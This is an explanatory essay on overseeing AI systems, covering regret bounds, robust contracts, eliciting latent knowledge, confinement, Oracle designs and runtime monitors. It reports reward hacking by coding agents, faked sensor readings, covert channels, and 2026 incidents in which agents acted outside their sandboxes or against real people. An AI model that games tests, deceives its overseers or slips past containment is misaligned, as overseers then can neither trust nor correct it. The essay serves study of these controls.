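Theorists call L − L* the regret. For 10,000 deliveries and ten programs, it is at most about 107. The bound holds for every sequence of outcomes, even one an enemy arranged, as long as the enemy can't foresee the firm's random choices. The firm never has to predict which route a program will suggest. However, it can only expect to do nearly as well as the best of its ten programs, and all ten might be bad.

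How reassuring this is depends on the worst thing that can happen in one delivery. If a loss of 1 means arriving an hour late, the regret is at most 107 hours, or about 39 seconds per delivery. If a loss of 1 means a fatal crash, the same bound allows 107 more fatal crashes than the best program would have caused. The calculation also relies on later deliveries to bring down the average, and there won't be any if the first crash closes the firm.

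Christiano applies similar reasoning to an AI system that its developers keep retraining. He writes ρ for the largest loss a single decision can cause if all later decisions are good, and k for the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. The goal is to keep the system's total loss over T decisions within about ρk√T of a well-behaved system's. If ρ is £5 and k is 10, this is £5,000 over 10,000 decisions, ignoring constant factors, or 50p per decision. Over 40,000 decisions, it is £10,000, or 25p per decision. Christiano notes that the bound is meaningful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

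In this setting, developers can train the system on the situations that actually arise instead of imagining them beforehand. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts before the total loss grows large. Mathematicians have proved bounds on this loss for simple learning problems. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly, but he grants that nobody can prove it.

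Christiano also assumes that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or take control of resources from people. Retraining can't guarantee this limit on capability, because a system that exceeded it could stop the retraining. Even if every decision is low-stakes, he thinks the situation could still be very risky. Safeguards might force every large change to happen in thousands of small steps, and people might not understand any of the steps.

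### Paying for results

Economists have studied a similar problem in employment. A principal hires an agent and sees what the agent produces, but not how. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, asked how the principal should pay an agent who may have options the principal has never thought of.

Suppose the principal knows of one method that brings in £100 and costs the agent £25 in effort. The agent may know many others. The principal offers the agent half of whatever comes in.

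1. The known method would leave the agent with £50 − £25 = £25.
2. The agent will therefore choose another method only if it leaves the agent with at least £25 on average.
3. Effort never costs less than nothing, so the agent's pay must average at least £25.
4. The principal keeps a pound for every pound that the agent receives, and so also gets at least £25 on average.

The principal has to know that the first method really is open to the agent, but needs no list of the others. For a share α, the same reasoning guarantees the principal

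((1 − α)/α) × (100α − 25) = 125 − 100α − 25/α.

This is £22.50 for a share of 40%, £25 for 50% and £13.75 for 80%. The best share is the square root of 25/100, or 50%.

A bonus can leave the principal much worse off than a share of the revenue. Suppose the principal pays £50 whenever the agent brings in at least £60. An agent with an effortless way to bring in exactly £60 will use it and collect £50, leaving the principal £10. With a half share, the same agent would also choose the effortless method, but the principal would get £30. Carroll proved that no other fixed payment rule can guarantee the principal more than the best share does. *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* (Kambhampati, 2022) showed that the principal can do better still by choosing the share at random.

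The second step assumes that the agent maximises expected pay minus the cost of effort. As with debaters, an AI system may come out of training with some other aim. If it cared more about that aim than about its reward, it might choose a method that earned no reward.

Carroll also assumes that output can't fall below a known minimum, which is zero in this example. Suppose some unknown method could lose the principal £10,000. The best rule then pays the agent about 5% of the difference between the result and that loss, or about £502 for work worth £100. Even this rule guarantees only that the principal will lose no more than about £880 on average, so the principal would do better not to hire anyone.

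Carroll warns that the model doesn't suit cases where the agent could gain a lot from bad actions, such as stealing the output. The principal must also be able to see the true output, because an agent who could make £0 of output look like £1,000 would collect £500.

### High scores without the work

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score without doing the work the score should measure. It is common in programming, where developers often let automatic tests decide whether an AI agent has succeeded. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes evaluations of OpenAI's model o3 by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The model reward hacked in 0.7% of its runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another. METR suggests this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring program in the second set, though those tasks were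 also harder.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as building a database. The agents could see and run tests of each feature, but not a hidden set of tests that used several features together, as the written requirements demanded. Every leading agent passed nearly all of the visible tests, but many of their programs failed the hidden ones. The gap between the two pass rates grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines of code, but it reached 100 for some tasks over 25,000 lines.

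One agent produced 2,900 lines of code that only memorised the visible tests. Not every failure was so deliberate, because a program can also pass easy tests and fail hard ones when the agent makes mistakes or doesn't finish, and the gap includes these cases. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is also consistent with many of the failures being unintentional. The distinction hardly matters to an owner who sees only the visible tests, because a broken program that passes them gets the same score as a working one.

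To separate cheating from poor work, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined the records of 3,810 successful runs. They counted a run as reward hacking only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly used an illegitimate shortcut that affected its grade. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, they found the following:

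| Developer | Model | Passed tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 24% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 73% |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6-Sol | 68% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 0% |

The models did not all work under the same conditions, so Luo and colleagues present these figures only as a description of what happened. On the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, the rate was 67% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1, so the later model passing fewer tasks doesn't fully explain the fall.

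We would expect these falls from Christiano's low-stakes argument if the developers noticed the problem and trained it away, though the data don't show why the rates fell. The rates for two successive models can be 24% and 73%, so it seems premature to claim, as one reader commented on Christiano's essay, that existing techniques have solved alignment in the low-stakes setting.

A low rate of shortcuts may also mean that shortcuts were unavailable. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models new problems in an environment where they had no way to obtain the answers. On the hardest problems, nearly every model tried to obtain them anyway. Luo and colleagues examined only successful runs, so their rates leave out attempts like these that failed.

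Measured cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) reports that four leading models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks in a benchmark that could be passed only by cheating, and on at most 2% in another. An overseer therefore can't use the rate from one benchmark to predict how often a model will cheat on a different job.

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that models learn to hack because training rewards only the final answer. A model that guesses and then checks its guess sometimes earns the reward, whereas a model that gives up never does. If this is right, developers could reduce hacking by also penalising bad methods, but they would then have to judge methods as well as results.

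More training on the same score doesn't necessarily help. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models played simple grid games with a visible score and a hidden one that also counted safety. Leading models often got high visible scores and low hidden ones without any training on the games. Further training of smaller models didn't fix this, because before finding the safe strategy, they settled on another that earned rewards. In one game, models scored well on safety only because they misunderstood the rules.

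Developers can repair a test once they know how agents exploit it. Luo and colleagues found that blocking a known shortcut wasn't always enough, because agents could sometimes reach the same information another way. In three case studies, they kept repairing the tasks and running new agents on them until no agent they tested exploited them. The test's designer has to predict how it could fail, and each repair covers only failures someone has already thought of or seen.

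### The diamond in the vault

Luo and colleagues could identify cheating because they had a record of every step and could understand it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers what an overseer could do without that understanding.

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. It can carry out plans too complicated for people to follow. Afterwards, the owner looks at the camera and rewards the system if the diamond appears to be there. However, a plan that keeps thieves out earns the same reward as one that lets them take the diamond and fakes the camera image. Adding more cameras makes deception harder, but Christiano and colleagues assume that a capable enough system could fool any set of sensors.

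Suppose the owner also has a model that accurately predicts what the camera will show. To do this, the model may need to represent whether someone has tampered with the camera. The owner wants to train a second program, the reporter, to read this information out of the model and answer "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Researchers call the problem of training an honest reporter "eliciting latent knowledge."

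The forum post *Core Assumptions of ELK* explains that the reporter might turn out to be either a direct translator, which answers according to what the model represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which answers according to what people would believe. ARC's *ELK prize results* compares a world where the diamond is safe with one where a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. People would see the same picture in both worlds, so a human simulator gives the same answer in both.

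The owner can mark the reporter's answers only in cases where the truth is known. People's beliefs are correct in those cases, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same marks.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). In their example, an AI system learns to say whether code is correct, and an engineer marks its answers. Even if the engineer makes no mistakes during training, the system may learn to predict the engineer's opinion instead of reporting its own. The difference appears only later, when the system is given code with a bug that the engineer would miss.

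The theorem applies to any training method that judges only behaviour and has no preference among systems that perform equally well. It shows that such a method may produce a human simulator, but not that it will. A second theorem gives a stronger result if the engineer makes systematic mistakes. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one kind of bug. A system that honestly reports those bugs gets lower marks than one that has learned what the engineer overlooks. Any system that gets the best possible marks in all conditions must then be telling the engineer what the engineer already believes.

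Bellot and colleagues' medical AI posed a similar problem, because two different internal models fitted everything the observer had seen. More feedback of the same kind doesn't help in either case. The theorem doesn't rule out methods that examine how a system reaches its answers, or the possibility that training might favour the honest reporter for another reason, such as its being easier to learn.

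### Looking for signs of tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four sets of test cases for methods that look inside a model. One set consists of short programs in which a simulated robber and guard change the contents of a vault holding a diamond. Three measurements then indicate whether the diamond is still there. In some cases, all three indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone.

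A detection method receives two groups of cases. In the first, the actions are simple enough for people to be sure that the measurements are right. In the second, some measurements are false, and nothing marks which ones. The first group depends on predicting consequences, since someone has to understand what the simple actions do.

One method detects tampering by starting with cases where the measurements disagree. For example, if the hardness reading indicates a diamond but the shine reading doesn't, something may have interfered with one of them. Roger and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the model's internal activity in these cases, then used it to look for cases where tampering had fully succeeded. The method works only if some tampering attempts visibly fail, and a very capable system might leave few such failures.

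Roger and colleagues' methods beat simple baselines on three of the four sets but didn't reach the best possible performance. The simple baselines did better than the more elaborate methods on the other set, where the measurements were test results and the question was whether a piece of code really worked. Roger and colleagues consider this set the closest to a problem that developers will soon face.

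ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes a more general approach. The owner starts with many cases in which the diamond was certainly safe and finds an explanation of why the model predicted a diamond on camera. Normally the reason is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new plan, the owner asks whether the model predicts the picture for the same reason. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two frames of video, the camera shows the same picture for a different reason.

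Every way of fooling the camera would make the usual explanation fail, so the owner doesn't have to list them. The owner still needs a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find one inside a large model. ARC had neither, and acknowledged that finding explanations might be impossible. An unusual reason can also be harmless, as when the owner moves the diamond to a better shelf.

Simpler detectors flag unusual internal activity without explaining it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose tested many of them in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) and found some worked well on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task. They concluded that such detectors might be good enough for low-stakes uses but need considerable improvement before anyone relies on them for high-stakes ones.

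*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a newer method and tests it mainly on backdoors, hidden behaviours triggered by particular inputs. In language models, the method gave a random triggered input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one at least 98% of the time. Researchers had planted these backdoors, however, and a system that learned to tamper with measurements in the course of its work might show a less distinct pattern.

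### Harm that appears late

Even an accurate measurement can miss a failure if it comes too early. Suppose a construction company uses an AI system to design a roof coating and applies it to 200 houses a year. If the coating fails after fifteen years, the company will have treated 3,000 houses before the first complaint, so k, in Christiano's terms, is 3,000. At £10,000 per repair, the company faces a £30 million bill before it can correct anything.

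Paying by results has the same difficulty. If the company pays for the design after one year, Carroll's guarantee covers only the first year's results, and the company pays as much for a coating that lasts two years as for one that lasts fifty. The company could wait fifteen years to pay, but it would still have to decide each spring whether to keep using the coating.

To find out sooner, engineers can expose samples to heat and ultraviolet light in a chamber for a few months and estimate from the results how the coating will age on a roof. This estimate is a consequence prediction, and its accuracy is limited by the engineers' understanding of how coatings age. If the company then rewards the AI system for designs that do well in the chamber, the system may find a coating that withstands heat and ultraviolet light but fails in the rain.

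Christiano accepts that developers can't compute the true value of every decision, because the facts that settle it may not emerge for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as a well-behaved one according to the best estimates available at the time, even though some of those estimates will be wrong.

Waiting doesn't reveal a harm that nobody measures. If the coating slowly releases a poison into the groundwater, the roofs will stay dry and the company will keep paying. Nobody will think to test the wells until someone suspects the coating.

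## Sandboxes and narrow output channels

When waiting for harm to appear is too dangerous, an overseer can restrict in advance how a system affects the outside world. Computer scientists call this confinement. The system may compute anything inside the barrier, but it can affect the outside world only through channels the overseer has listed, such as a screen or a network cable. A barrier that treats all programs alike doesn't have to recognise harmful ones, a task that Alfonseca and colleagues proved no program can do in every case.

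### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on private data. Suppose the program calculates the customer's tax. If it gets the tax wrong, the customer has the wrong figures as evidence, but the customer will probably never find out if it secretly passes their income to its author. Lampson wanted to stop any program from leaking data, whatever its code. A program that tries to leak may get stuck, because he didn't require every program to keep working under confinement.

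He listed several ways the program could leak data to its author. It could store the data until the author next used the program, write the data to a file the author can read, or send the author a message. It could also encode data in the customer's bill, if the author receives a copy. A bill that can be anything from £10.00 to £19.99 has 1,000 possible amounts, so it can carry almost ten bits, enough to reveal an income of up to a million pounds to the nearest thousand. Rounding bills down to whole pounds leaves ten amounts, or just over three bits. If the customer works out the bill from a published price list, the program can't use it to leak anything.

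Lampson's last example is harder to block. A program can alternate between heavy computation and idleness, and another program on the same machine can detect the pattern from changes in the machine's performance. He called this a covert channel, because nobody meant it to carry information. A faint signal makes the channel slow, but even at one bit per second, a program could leak a 128-bit secret key in about two minutes.

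The simplest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson thought this impractical, since even innocent-looking requests to the operating system can leak data. The alternatives are to list and block every channel, or to accept a small leak and limit its rate. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. An overseer who relies on such a list therefore assumes a capability bound, namely that the system can't reach the outside by an unlisted route. That assumption becomes less safe as the system gets better at finding routes.

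### Noninterference

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined exactly what it means for one user of a computer to have no effect on another. Suppose Alice and Bob share a computer that records every command they type. Delete Bob's commands from the record and run the rest again from the start. If Alice sees the same output as before, and would do so for every possible record, Bob does not interfere with Alice. Write w for the record, P(w) for the record without Bob's commands, and out(w) for what Alice sees at the end. The condition is

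out(w) = out(P(w)) for every w.

For example, Alice and Bob might share a disk with 100 gigabytes free. Bob saves a 40-gigabyte file that Alice has no permission to open. When she asks how much space is left, the computer shows 60 gigabytes instead of the 100 it would have shown if Bob had saved nothing. Bob is therefore interfering with Alice, and could send her a message by saving and deleting files. If each of them has a separate 50 gigabytes, she sees the same figure whatever he does.

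The condition covers every record, so it is a worst-case guarantee, and nobody has to predict what Bob will type. *Proof of Separability* (Rushby, 1982) gives a way to prove a similar property, that each user of a shared machine sees only what a private machine would show. As with the proofs about seL4, the guarantee covers only what the model of the machine includes. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge that users may also get information by means outside the system, and don't try to describe those means. If the model leaves out how long Alice waits for a reply, Bob may still be able to signal to her by slowing the computer down. Hardware flaws can also break the barrier, as when a program changes its neighbours' memory by repeatedly reading its own. Because of these gaps, trusting the barrier relies on another capability bound.

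If Bob is an AI system and Alice stands for everyone else, perfect noninterference would make the system useless. Nobody would see its answers, so the overseer has to open at least one channel.

### Walls, doors and guards

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), picture a wall with a guarded door around everything that needs protection. Their principles for designing such barriers include least privilege, which means giving each program only the permissions its job requires.

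*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example of an agent with too much access. A company uses an AI agent to install software updates and lets it write to any file on the company's computers. A malicious employee asks the agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs. If the agent had been able to change only the software it updates, the deletion would have failed, even though nobody had foreseen the request.

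Another principle, complete mediation, requires the guard to check permission at every access. Suppose an agent has permission to read the payroll files during an audit. If the guard checks this permission only once and stores the result, the agent may still be able to read the files after the audit ends. The agencies warn that attackers can exploit outdated approvals.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing access by default and listing what is allowed, instead of listing what is forbidden. If someone leaves a necessary file off the list of permitted ones, the program stops working and people soon notice, whereas perhaps nobody notices a dangerous file missing from a list of forbidden ones, because the program keeps working. A list of permissions also requires less foresight, because the overseer only has to work out what the job needs and what harm those permissions could do.

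One way to grant permissions is to issue a "capability", which in computer security means an unforgeable ticket that gives its holder access to a particular object. An agent whose only ticket is for reading one folder cannot access anything else. If it delegates work to a second agent, it can pass on that ticket or a more limited one. CoSAI, an industry coalition for AI security, recommends narrowing authority at each delegation.

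CoSAI describes an agent that cancelled a gym reservation it shouldn't have, using access it legitimately had. The permission specified which function the agent could call, but not whose reservations it could change. A credential limited to one customer's reservations would have prevented this, but a stronger sandbox would not.

### One answer out of eight

Suppose a town wants to drill a well and has eight possible sites. It asks an AI system to choose one, and the system can return only a number from 1 to 8. The answer contains three bits of information, because 2³ = 8. Before asking, the overseer studies all eight sites and replaces any where drilling would do unacceptable harm.

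Whichever number the system returns, the town will drill at a site that the overseer has already judged acceptable. The overseer doesn't need to predict the answer or assume anything about the system's aims. The worst a hostile system can do is choose the driest site. But the overseer does have to predict the consequences of drilling at each of the eight sites, and the guarantee is only as reliable as the least reliable of those predictions.

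The channel must also carry no more than the three bits needed to name one of the eight sites. If the system has a minute to answer and can choose the second in which it does so, it can send 8 × 60 = 480 different signals, or almost nine bits. The overseer can prevent this by always displaying the answer at the end of the minute. Silence would be a ninth answer, so the display should show one of the eight sites even if the system returns nothing.

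Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call this design a low-bandwidth Oracle, where an Oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions. They point out that individually safe answers may be dangerous together. Suppose an overseer is confident that any five-bit message is safe, but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires ten bits. The overseer could ask two systems for five bits each. Each system can send 32 different messages, but together they can form 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations that the overseer hasn't judged.

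Two systems could each supply half of a harmful message if the overseer can't check either half until both have arrived. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore advise checking and rewarding the first answer before asking for the second. A single system that answers many questions poses the same problem, so they require it to care only about the reward for its next answer. The single question about the well didn't need this assumption about incentives.

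For more general questions, they suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. This requires a bound on what the system can achieve with a given number of letters, which is hard to set because even a four-letter word like "fire" can empty a theatre.

### Free text, code and plans

A system that can only choose among eight sites can't suggest a ninth, or tell the town that a pipe from the next valley would be cheaper. Allowing more answers makes the system more useful, but the overseer soon has too many to judge in advance. The table assumes that the overseer takes one minute to judge each answer and works around the clock.

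| Permitted output | Possible answers | Time to judge them all |
|---|---|---|
| One of eight sites | 8 | 8 minutes |
| A whole number from 0 to 999 | 1,000 | 17 hours |
| Any four letters | 456,976 | 317 days |
| Any ten letters | about 141 trillion | about 270 million years |

With free text, the overseer has to wait for the system's answer and judge that one. This takes less work than judging every possible answer, but the system may have written the answer to mislead its reader. The guarantee then depends on how well the reader can judge it, rather than on the barrier.

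Code written by a confined system can do things the system cannot do directly. If someone runs the code on a computer connected to the internet, it can use that connection. Lampson's rule was that any untrusted program called by a confined program must be confined too. An overseer can apply the same rule by running the system's code in another sandbox, or can ask for a proof of what the code does. But code meant to run a factory will eventually have to leave the sandbox.

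A sandbox can't confine the people who carry out a system's plan. A plan for reorganising a hospital can affect everything the hospital's managers control, even if the system that wrote it has no connection to the hospital's computers. To approve the plan, the overseer has to predict what the managers will do with it and what will follow, and even a perfect sandbox doesn't make that easier.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

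Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, allows answers of any length but is meant to remove the system's reason to manipulate its readers. They illustrate it with an experiment in which a system predicts the profits of fictional companies and its predictions influence investors and customers. If people read a prediction, the company earns 70% of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60% of the predicted amount.

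Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read a system's prediction of its earnings, but 4.2 plus 0.6 times the predicted figure if people did. If the system predicts 6 and people read it, the company earns 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, and the prediction is wrong. A system rewarded for accuracy would do better to predict 10.5, because reading that prediction would cause people to act in ways that bring earnings to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. A more capable system with more freedom in what it writes might find answers that persuade its readers to release it.

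The counterfactual design works as follows:

1. The system gives its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it. A random draw then decides.
2. Usually, the overseer shuts the system down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
3. Occasionally, the draw hides the answer from everyone. An automatic program waits for the real outcome and rewards the system according to how close its answer was.

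Let F be the real outcome and o the system's answer, and suppose the score for a hidden answer is −(F − o)². The average score is then

−Var(F | hidden) − (E[F | hidden] − o)²,

where E[F | hidden] is the average outcome when nobody reads the answer, and Var(F | hidden) measures how much the outcome varies around it. A hidden answer can't influence the outcome, so the system can affect only the second term. It does best by setting o equal to E[F | hidden], which is 6 in the example. When Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 companies, its error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for those that people read.

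The error is useful when the prediction is a warning. A city that asks how many people will catch flu next winter wants to know how many would catch it if the city did nothing, so that it can prevent those cases. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes this point about questions on future risks, where a good prediction turns out wrong because people act on it.

The design limits the overseer to questions whose right answers the automatic program can find out. If the overseer asks whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to test the treatment whenever the draw hides the system's answer. The overseer also can't ask a second system the same question when the first system's answer is hidden, because if the first system expected this, it would predict what happens when people read the second system's answer.

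Hiding answers is wasteful too. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, the system learns from only 1% of the questions. The 2021 variant avoids losing real answers by hiding answers only in the world model that the system uses to plan.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument assumes that the system cares only about its reward. If only one answer in a hundred is hidden and scored, an inaccuracy that would lower the score by one point lowers the average reward by only 0.01 points, so even a weak interest in something else might outweigh it. The system must also be unable to predict which answers will be hidden. If it knew that people would read an answer, it would know that its reward would be zero whatever it wrote, and it would have no reason to be accurate.

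An accurate answer can do harm even if the system has no goal of manipulating anyone. If the system predicts that a bank will run short of money next month, customers who read the prediction may withdraw their savings and ruin the bank within days. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) lists this effect of predictions on outcomes, known as performativity, among the basic problems with question-answering systems. The counterfactual design removes one incentive to cause such effects, but the overseer still has to predict how readers will react.

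### Isolating AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated and acted outside their test environment, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The assumed capability bound, that the agents couldn't do this, was false.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company is putting code written by models into more isolated sandboxes and has added network controls, so that breaking into one program doesn't by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It is also developing ways to use its own models to test these barriers continuously with simulated attacks.

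If each of two barriers fails against one attack in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail against only one in 10,000. But if both barriers rely on the same piece of software, a single flaw in it may defeat both. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism, which is to share as little as possible between users, is a good rule for barriers too. Simulated attacks can reveal flaws before an agent exploits them, but finding none is reassuring only if the simulated attacker is about as capable as the agent.

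The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in the same month. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). They did this without breaking out of the sandbox, through an internet connection that AISI had deliberately left open so that they could download tools. The channel was on AISI's list, but AISI had not anticipated what the agents would use it for.

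AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access instead of allowing it by default. It also advises that containment "should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". An evaluator who follows this advice doesn't need to assume anything about an agent's incentives, but does have to work out what the agent could do through every open channel.

AISI released software for isolating agents in 2025. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* separates three kinds of restriction: which tools a model can use, whether it can reach the computer that hosts the sandbox, and what it can contact over a network. AISI says evaluators find it hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue goals of its own. A program outside the sandbox sends the model's commands into it, and AISI is considering how to protect that program in case a future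 agent attacks it from inside.

The six agencies likewise tell organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put containment and the ability to undo mistakes ahead of efficiency. They recommend keeping high-risk agents separate and giving agents no permission to write to logs, so that they can't alter the record of their actions. They also advise using agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. That last restriction rules out much of what a capable agent could do, but it limits the damage if the list of channels is incomplete.

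## Checking each action before it takes effect

A sandbox determines which channels a system can use, but AISI's agents acted against real people through a channel that AISI had opened on purpose. An overseer can also examine what a system tries to do with each channel. A runtime monitor is a program that checks each action once the overseen system has proposed it, then allows, blocks or replaces it. This doesn't require predicting what the system will propose, but deciding which actions the monitor should stop does require predicting their consequences.

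### What a monitor can enforce

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read private files and send messages, but wants it never to send a message after reading a private file. A monitor can enforce this rule by remembering a single fact. Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, describes a monitor like this as an automaton, a machine that moves between a set of states. This one has two:

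| State | Agent tries to read a private file | Agent tries to send a message | Agent tries anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| No private file read yet | Allow, and move to the second state | Allow | Allow |
| Private file read | Allow | Halt the agent | Allow |

The monitor doesn't analyse the agent's code, so it can be used even on programs that are impossible to analyse. However, somebody has to define "send a message", because an agent could also leak the private data by uploading a document or requesting a web page whose address contains it. Schneider warns that the definition must cover every way of sending, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The monitor must also be isolated from the agent, which could otherwise alter the monitor's record of what the agent has read.

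Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program run and halt it can enforce safety properties and nothing else. The argument has three steps:

1. The monitor sees only the run in progress, so the rule must judge each run on its own, without comparing it to other runs that might have happened.
2. The program could stop at any moment, so the monitor can't let it break the rule in the hope that it will make amends later.
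3. The monitor has to step in at some point, so every forbidden run must break the rule within a finite number of steps.

Write σ for a run, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and Γ for the set of permitted runs. Γ is a safety property if

whenever σ is not in Γ, there is an i such that no continuation of σ[..i] is in Γ.

In the company's case, i is the step at which the agent sends a message after reading a private file.

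Noninterference fails the first condition because whether Bob's commands affect what Alice sees depends on what she would have seen if he had typed something else, and the monitor has a record only of what he did type. The company's rule is a cruder substitute. It stops the agent from leaking a private file in a message, but it also stops it from telling a colleague that a meeting starts at three.

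The rule that every paying customer must eventually receive the service fails the third condition, because the service could still arrive no matter how long the customer has waited. A monitor can stop a seller from doing anything else until the customer receives the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. Suppose nobody may wait more than 60 seconds for a printer. The monitor can detect the moment a wait exceeds the limit, but it can't prevent the violation by halting the program that is using the printer, because time keeps passing.

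### Holding actions back

*Edit automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can also suppress a program's actions and insert their own. These powers let a monitor enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

For example, a travel company might require its booking program to pay for every hotel room it reserves. A reservation breaks this rule until the program pays for it. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to forbid the reservation, since the program might stop before paying. An editing monitor can hold the reservation until the program issues the payment, then send both to the hotel. If the program never pays, the monitor never sends the reservation.

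This works only if the program can pay before receiving the hotel's reply. If the program needs a booking number to pay, the monitor has to let the reservation through and cancel it if no payment follows. The monitor's designer must then know what a cancellation costs.

### Shields for systems that learn

A monitor that waits until an action would cause immediate harm may intervene too late. If a car is speeding towards a cliff, the monitor has to brake while the car still has room to stop. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, show how to calculate when to intervene. They call their monitor a shield and use it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards.

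In one example, a program learns to control the water supply to a heated tank while using as little energy as possible. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second when the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change.

The shield must not open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because 6 litres could flow in before the valve can close again. It also must not close the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because 3 litres could flow out before the valve can reopen. Between these limits, the program can open or close the valve freely, provided it follows the three-second rule.

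For more complicated cases, a computer can find the limits as follows:

1. It starts with the set of all situations that satisfy the specification.
2. It removes every situation in which each available action could lead outside the set, given some possible behaviour of the surroundings.
3. It repeats the second step until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then allows an action only if it leads to one of the remaining situations no matter how the environment behaves. Alshiekh and colleagues proved that the shield interferes as little as possible, meaning that it blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with its model, the action could lead to a violation that nothing the program did later could rule out.

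The shield can list the safe actions before the program chooses, or correct the choice afterwards. The second method also works with a finished program that has no information about the shield. But if developers reward the program for the corrected action as though it had chosen that action, the program never learns to avoid the unsafe one, so the shield must stay on after training.

In a simulation of a car driving around a block, an unshielded program was still crashing at the end of training, but a shielded one learned faster and never crashed. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out, without lowering the program's score. The shield took its information directly from the game's simulator, whereas a shield on a real submarine would have to rely on sensors.

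Alshiekh and colleagues say their method's main downside is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe, and they consider this need unavoidable. The model describes the tank or the road, but not how the learning program chooses its actions. The good regulator theorem doesn't require a model of the program either.

### Can the vehicle still stop?

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, gives a machine two controllers. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally operates the machine. A simpler backup controller that engineers trust takes over if the machine is about to reach a state from which the backup couldn't bring it to safety.

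Suppose a driverless vehicle is travelling along a straight track at 20 m/s, and a monitor checks it every half second. The vehicle can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², and its backup controller can brake at 5 m/s². The monitor works out the worst case:

1. The advanced controller accelerates as hard as it can for half a second. The vehicle covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s.
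2. The backup then brakes. The vehicle needs another 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m to stop.

The total is 54.35 m. For speed v, time between checks t, acceleration a and braking b, the general formula is

vt + at²/2 + (v + at)²/(2b).

If more than 54.35 m of track is clear, the monitor can allow any command for the next half second. Suppose 55 m is clear and the controller accelerates fully. At the next check, the vehicle is moving at 21 m/s with 44.75 m left. Accelerating fully for another half second and then stopping would take 59.15 m, so the backup brakes now and the vehicle stops with 0.65 m to spare. The monitor allows a command only if the vehicle will still have room to stop half a second later, so it never intervenes too late.

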